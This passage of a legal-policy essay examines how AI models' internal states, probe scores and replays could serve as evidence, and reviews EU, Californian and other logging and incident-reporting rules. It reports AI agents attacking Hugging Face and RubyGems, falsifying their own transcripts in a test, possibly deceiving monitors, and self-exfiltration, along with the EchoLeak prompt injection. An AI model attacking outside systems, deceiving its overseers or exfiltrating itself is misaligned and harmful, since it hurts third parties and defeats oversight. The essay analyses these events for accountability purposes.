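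The committee decided to consult technical experts in the autumn rather than send the revised draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The October symposium was meant to examine whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The committee met in Boston on 15 October, and Bellin's abstract, posted that day, treats the proposal as dead. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Neither source reports a formal vote to abandon it. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

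For now, a judge would apply the existing rules. Even if Rule 707 were in force, it would not stop the brother from using the scores to prove notice, because he would not be offering them as expert opinion for that purpose.

### Unfair prejudice

Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The label "user at risk: 0.94" could mislead jurors, who may take it to mean a 94% chance that the woman would die, or may assume that a number from inside the model must be more reliable than the words on the screen.

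A neutral name would reduce that risk, but when the log is used to prove notice, the label is part of the evidence because the safety team read it. A judge could admit the log with its original label and instruct the jury to consider it only as evidence of a warning, though such instructions don't always work. The company could also ask to show the 13 conversations that scored below the threshold, so that the jury doesn't see only the alarming ones.

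### Notice

The scores could help the brother prove several different things, and the theory he needs about the model's internal states varies greatly.

| What he wants to prove | What he has to show about the scores |
|---|---|
| The company had notice | They existed before the death, and staff saw them or should have |
| The design was defective | They were accurate enough to support a safer design |
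| An internal state caused a reply | Changing that state in a replay changes the reply |
| The model "knew" or "intended" something | They measure knowledge or intention, on a definition the court accepts |

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows that plaintiffs can make a detailed allegation that a developer had notice of a danger without relying on the model's activations. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued in a California court that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that the weekly number of flagged messages rose from two or three in December to more than 20 by April, and that OpenAI never ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

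A moderation system of this kind classifies messages and does not need to read the chatbot's activations. The parents need to show that OpenAI's system produced warnings in time and that a reasonable company would have acted on them. They do not have to show what ChatGPT understood. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It says that ChatGPT directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he got around the safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms. The figure may help OpenAI show that it responded, but it could also help the family show that the product repeatedly detected a risk.

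In the invented case, the safety team's weekly list is stronger evidence than the scores alone. Even if no employee ever opened the list, the brother could argue that the company should have known, since it built the detector to find people like his sister. The company's best answer may be that it had too many warnings to act on. Suppose 10 million people use the chatbot and the probe wrongly flags 1% of them each week. That is 100,000 people wrongly flagged each week, more than any safety team could call.

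Six consecutive weeks of flags can be much stronger evidence than one flag, depending on what causes the errors. If each week's errors were independent, the chance that a person at no risk would be flagged six weeks in a row would be one in a trillion. If the errors came from the same 100,000 people every week, perhaps because they write dark fiction, all 100,000 would be flagged six times. The company can find out which case is closer by reviewing a sample of accounts with repeated flags. If it never did, that is also evidence of how seriously it took the warnings.

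This use of the scores gives companies another reason not to record, but notice alone doesn't make a company liable. The brother also has to prove that the company owed his sister a duty, failed to take reasonable steps, and so contributed to her death. A company that reviewed the flags and responded sensibly should be better off with the record.

### Defect and cause

To prove a design defect, US courts often require evidence of a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the harm. The scores show that the company already had a cheap way to detect some users at risk. The brother's expert could propose that six weeks of high scores should lead to a review by a trained person rather than another helpline number. The scores' accuracy matters for this claim because the jury has to weigh the people this design would protect against the 100,000 it might wrongly disturb. If the company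 adopts the design only after the death, Rule 407 bars the brother from using the change to prove the defect, though he may use it to prove the design was feasible if the company disputes it.

Internal states bear on only one of the two questions about cause. An expert may be able to show by replay that a particular instruction or internal state led the chatbot to reassure the woman instead of urging her to get help. The other question is whether the reassurance contributed to her death, and answering it requires evidence about her from clinicians and people who knew her.

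### Whether the model "knew"

The case for using mental terms is that courts never observe human intentions either, and jurors infer them from what people do and from the circumstances. Functionalist philosophers define a mental state by what it does. If a state in the model tracks whether a user is in danger across very different wordings, persists through the conversation, combines with other information and changes the reply, it does much of what a belief does. Refusing to call it knowledge may be little more than a choice of words. Ordinary terms also help jurors, who may learn nothing from hearing about a direction in the residual stream.

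Opponents can reply that a model can represent a concept without taking an attitude towards it. A "suicide" feature might be active because the model treats the user as being in danger, because it treats her as a novelist, or because it is about to print a helpline number. Inferring intent from behaviour is also less reliable for a model than for a person, because jurors know from their own lives what people who act in a certain way usually intend, but have no experience of being a language model. Researchers can tell a model to lie and label the result, as the brain-scan researchers did with volunteers, but an instructed lie may not resemble what happened in the disputed conversation. Mental terms also imply blame, so a jury might punish a company for the model's supposed malice, or excuse the company because the model "decided" on its own.

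The objections are more persuasive for a trial today, even if the functionalists turn out to be right. Most of the validated tests needed to turn a functional claim into evidence do not exist yet, and in a case like the brother's, no one would have a legal reason to settle the question. A model is not a legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal refused to treat an airline's chatbot as separate from the airline. Under American agency law, a computer program is likewise a tool of the people who use it, so there is no employee whose knowledge the court could attribute to the company. The case would depend on what the company's staff knew or should have known.

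The question is harder to avoid when an offence requires intent. If a trading model places and cancels orders in a pattern that looks like spoofing, but no person planned it, prosecutors may be unable to prove anyone's intent. A feature labelled "deceive the market" would not prove the human intent that existing law assumes, though prosecutors might be tempted to use it as evidence. Legislators could address this more directly by basing liability on whether the firm knew, or recklessly ignored, what its model was likely to do.

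An expert can still give useful testimony without using the word "knew". The expert might testify that a certain state was strong when users described real plans and weak when they wrote fiction, that it was strong in this woman's last conversation, and that removing it changed the reply in 24 of 30 replays. The other side can test each of these claims.

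## Duties to keep logs and report incidents, and proposals to cover internal states

An expert can re-run a conversation only if the company still has the transcript, the exact model and the settings it used. Legislators could require companies to keep all three. So far they have mostly required developers to report serious incidents, with few rules about what evidence to keep. The EU will also require logs for some AI systems, starting in December 2027. No known law mentions activations. The nearest wording is in a draft international standard, which says logs can include "model state".

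### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as recruitment, education and border control, and AI in some regulated products. The German engineering association VDE explains in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the logs should reveal risks and significant changes to the system, help its provider monitor it after release, and help the organisations that use it to monitor its operation.

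The provider largely decides which events to log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Modern face recognition usually works by comparing lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep those numbers.

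Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires organisations that use the systems to do the same. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough for the man in the Tylenol case if he complained within weeks, but not if he first saw a lawyer a year later.

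These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

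An ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk just because somebody asks it about medicine. The Tylenol chatbot might count as high-risk if the company sold it as a medical device that needed outside approval. Otherwise, Article 12 would not apply to the conversation.

### The draft logging standard

Companies often comply with EU product law by following technical standards, because the law presumes that a product meeting an officially recognised standard satisfies the matching legal requirement. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two draft standards that support Article 12: ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1, the European standard that will connect it to the Act.

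The draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and "status snapshots" among the many things that logs "can include". A snapshot records conditions at one moment, "such as memory usage, model state or active components". A company could store activations under this heading but would not have to, because ISO standards use "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements. The draft doesn't define "model state", which might mean only whether a model was running and which version it was.

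Most of the requirements concern how an organisation designs its log. The organisation must consider risk when deciding which events to record, explain its criteria, and justify any limits due to storage, computing power or privacy. A company that recorded no internal states could cite all three, but it would have to put its reasons in writing, and the man's lawyer could request that document in discovery.

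A readout could also enter the log as an alert. Under the draft, organisations are to log certain events found by automated monitoring, including attacks and inputs unlike those the system was designed for. If a company used an activation probe to detect attacks, the probe's alerts would probably count as such events. A "dangerous dose" score of 0.11 would trigger no alert, so the log would not include it.

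The required contents suit software that visibly breaks down. In VDE's summary, they include error codes, the severity of the problem, retry attempts, recovery steps, and details such as timestamps and component identifiers. The Tylenol chatbot, by contrast, gave a fluent but dangerous answer and produced no error code.

The draft went to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. A revised version entered its final ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, and the European edition is scheduled for June 2027. The wording on "model state" could still change.

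### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply.

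| | California's SB 53 | EU Article 55 and the Code | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | The same, without the Code's addition |
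| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Contents of the report | Date, reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, short description | Chain of events, the model's role, analysis of the root cause, response | Details of the incident and its likely link to the system, followed by the provider's investigation |
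| Evidence to keep | None specified for incidents | Information gathered for the report, for five years | Logs for six months; no alteration that could affect later analysis before telling the authorities |
| Power to investigate | No special power | The European Commission can demand information and access to the model | National authorities can demand documents, logs and, in some cases, source code |

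New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that none of the three state laws specifies what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. (SB 53 does have a five-year retention rule, but it covers information that developers redact from their published safety documents.)

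The EU's Code comes closest to requiring an explanation of what happened inside the model. An incident report must analyse the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. A developer that used probes or replays to explain an output would presumably describe the results. But a developer that read only the transcript could also comply, and the five-year rule would not require it to keep activations it never collected.

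Article 73 has the most useful evidence rule. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis. This protects the model, which an expert needs for a replay. But the rule doesn't ban changes after that notice or require the provider to keep a working copy of the original.

China's rules also require providers of deepfake services to remove illegal or harmful content, preserve records and report promptly to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). That description does not indicate that the records include what the model computed.

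The Tylenol case would probably fall outside SB 53, because the man's injury involved neither a catastrophic risk nor a loss of control in the usual sense. In the EU, the chatbot's developer might have to report the injury under Article 55 of the AI Act if the chatbot ran on one of the most capable models. The Act covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to serious harm to a person's health.

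### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

Californian officials said a large cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

Under the wording of California's SB 53, the incident fairly clearly did not have to be reported. The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and none was reported. A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and nothing suggests harm on that scale.

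The deception provision is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. Some agents had falsified their own transcripts in a test meant to measure their hacking, not their honesty. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI, the legal research group behind *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues in its proposals for amending SB 53 that no developer can make this judgment with confidence.

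SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. LawAI says public information does not show whether the unreleased model behind most of the attack exceeded that figure.

Internal states could matter most for SB 53's deception provision. A developer might need to decide whether an agent wrote a false entry to mislead its monitors or made a mistake. A validated probe for deception could help, but it would provide little evidence of whether the deception had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

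#### The EU's answer

The EU's definition of a serious incident, which was written for finished AI systems, may leave out some cyberattacks. LawAI concludes that "harm to property" appears to mean physical damage, which would exclude an attack that only compromised servers. The Commission's guidelines do include serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code uses similar wording. The guidelines don't bind courts or companies, but the Commission enforces these rules and says it will follow its own interpretation.

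The guidelines give the example of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. This reading is sensible because the reports are meant to inform regulators about dangerous models.

It is less clear whether the Act covered the models involved. The Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026 while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident under the Act, and that a useful report had to cover the unreleased model too. If every agent had run on the unreleased model, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

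OpenAI's other decisions suggest that the duty left it considerable discretion. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Even a complete report would not have let outsiders examine the model's internal states. Kara's brief notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation. After the attack, OpenAI encrypted the unreleased model and kept it from the outside investigators. In some circumstances, the Commission can demand access to a model through an interface or other suitable technical means, which might allow a replay. It would have to do so while the company could still run the model.

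### Proposals to preserve more evidence

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what an investigator needs. It divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include training data and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and malicious text that an agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did with its inputs, and are divided into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action.

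In the Tylenol reply, an observation error would mean that the number 8,000 had little effect on the model's computation. An error of understanding would mean that the number had an effect but the model did not represent the dose as dangerous. A decision-making error would mean that the model represented the danger and still produced a soothing answer. An error of action might mean that the model began a warning but ran out of permitted length. The logged text could reveal an error of action, but it could not easily distinguish between the other three, each of which requires a different repair.

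Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors by observable behaviour, without assuming that a model thinks like a person. They identify these errors mainly from the chain of thought, which they acknowledge does not always reflect the computation behind an answer.

They recommend that companies keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component of the system, such as filters and tools. Companies should also keep the model version, the random seeds and other settings, and a history of changes. Investigators of severe incidents should be able to re-run the same version in the same software environment, with access to the model's internal workings where justified. One reason they give is to learn which "concepts or features" explain the model's behaviour.

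This list comes closer to an internal-state record than anything in current law. It leaves out stored activations, but an investigator with everything on it could recompute most of them. The main omissions are technical details that affect whether the recomputed activations exactly match the originals, such as how the server grouped requests.

In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data, a flaw known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues say that public information is not enough to tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They ask for logs and reasoning traces to settle this. If the traces do not mention the email, replaying the incident with a tested probe might also help.

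#### The recommendations for legislators

Kara's brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.
4. Make it easier to identify which agent took an action.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report.
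7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons.

The fifth matters most for internal states, but GovAI's summary of the brief does not list the data or mention activations. If the data included only transcripts, an investigator would still lack the model.

LawAI's proposals respond to an order from California's governor asking state agencies to recommend changes to the law. They would require developers to report autonomous cyberattacks and cases where a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not these cause harm. Both changes would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack. LawAI would also include near misses and apply the duty to every foundation model a frontier developer makes, including unreleased ones.

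LawAI's proposal would require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems with outside experts. The proposal doesn't name activations or readouts, but "evidence" is broad enough to include existing probe scores, and the power to examine a system might cover replay. A company could still argue that old weights are not evidence of an incident, so the law should mention old weights explicitly.

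Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act but has not passed it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July 2026 version of the bill, describes mandatory reporting, including of deception that occurs outside tests designed to elicit it. The bill's emergency powers would apply only when a single incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A duty to report deception would give regulators a reason to examine a model's internal states, but they could be sure of being able to do so only if the law also required the model to be preserved.

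### What a clause on internal states would need

Since replay is usually far cheaper than storing activations, a law should require companies to keep what a replay needs and any readouts they have already made. A clause along these lines might contain six parts:

- **Trigger.** The duty begins when a company learns that its model may have contributed to a death, serious injury or major damage, or that the model has attacked an outside system or evaded its controls, even if nobody was hurt. A credible complaint from an injured user is enough.
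- **Run and model.** The company keeps the exact tokens, hidden instructions, tool results and settings. It also keeps the weights and a working version of the software.
- **Readouts.** The company keeps every readout and activation it has already stored from the run, including scores below the alarm threshold. It also keeps the probe or other tool, with its training examples and test results.
- **Retention.** The company keeps this material for five years, or until any legal proceedings end if that is later, and then deletes the personal data.
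- **Custody.** Within 24 hours, the company sends hashes of the files to an outside body. An independent custodian holds an encrypted copy of the logs, while the weights stay with the company.
- **Access.** Government investigators can run their own tools on a replay under supervision. An injured person's expert can do the same with a court's permission, and can take away the results.

The Hugging Face attack shows roughly how much replaying runs could save compared with storing activations. Suppose its 700 agents each processed two million tokens, or 1.4 billion in all, on the 70-billion-weight model used in the earlier examples. Their activations at every layer would take up about 1.8 PB, and storing them for five years would cost about $2.3 million at Amazon's standard prices or $109,000 in its cheapest archive. The text would take up 5.6 GB. Storing the model's 140 GB of weights for five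 years would cost about $190, and replaying every run once would cost about $400. The model in the attack may have been much larger, but replay would probably still be far cheaper.

The clause can't preserve anything the company deleted before the trigger, so it also needs a minimum period for keeping ordinary transcripts. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it found a violation of its policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements under which they kept nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as financial decisions. That could reasonably include a chatbot that gives medical advice, but a longer period for every conversation would be hard to reconcile with privacy law.

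A model's developer may not be the one running it. If a hospital runs an open model on its own servers, the developer has no record of the conversation, so the clause would have to bind whoever holds each part, as Articles 19 and 26(6) do for ordinary logs.

A company might object that somebody could steal a dangerous model it was forced to keep. The clause should allow encryption as long as the company can still decrypt and run the model under controlled conditions. It should also require the company to test this periodically.

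At present, it would be a mistake for legislators to go further and require particular readouts, such as a deception score for every agent. Probes often fail on unfamiliar data, and a legal requirement could lead companies to keep using a poor probe because the law specified it. The clause above lets investigators apply better tools later.

### Safe harbours and the victim's need for proof

A developer that reports an incident may give regulators and plaintiffs evidence to use against it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit at the start and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

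Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the Commission could treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

The argument for safe harbours is strongest for near misses, because outsiders may never discover one that a company keeps quiet. It is also particularly strong for internal states, because a company that replays an incident may find that a probe for deception gave a high reading, and its lawyers may therefore prefer that it not investigate. If regulators promised not to fine the company for what it finds and reports, it would be more willing to do so.

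But people harmed by AI already learn little from these reports, which SB 53 exempts from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, and that even those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. The public will get only an annual summary, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as first due on 1 January 2027. An injured person might never find out that the developer had reported the fault. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also says it is unclear what consequences a report will have.

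*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users and victims among those who could report harm. If the man in the Tylenol case could file a report himself, his report could trigger the duty to preserve evidence even if the company reported nothing. He should also receive confirmation that the company has preserved the run.

The best compromise is to protect the company's report and its candid analysis, but not the underlying evidence. Regulators could agree not to fine a company for an incident it promptly reported, and a court could keep the company's written conclusions from the jury, much as US law does with NTSB accident reports. The transcript, the weights and any scores from the original run would remain available in discovery. A company that failed to preserve them would lose this protection.

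This compromise is easier to accept for AI models than in aviation, where an investigator's analysis may be difficult to replace because nobody can fly a wrecked aircraft again. The man loses the company's own explanation of what went wrong, but if the company has preserved the model, his expert can replay it to repeat the company's experiments and add others.

An injured user may still need the report itself to prove notice. Suppose the company reported in March that its chatbot gave dangerous advice about painkillers, and the user took an overdose in June as a result. The report would be some of the best evidence that the company knew about the fault beforehand. A safe harbour should therefore let him prove what fault the company reported and when. This might make companies a little less candid, but a company that leaves a dangerous fault in place for three months after reporting it has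 a weak claim to protection from anyone it then injures.
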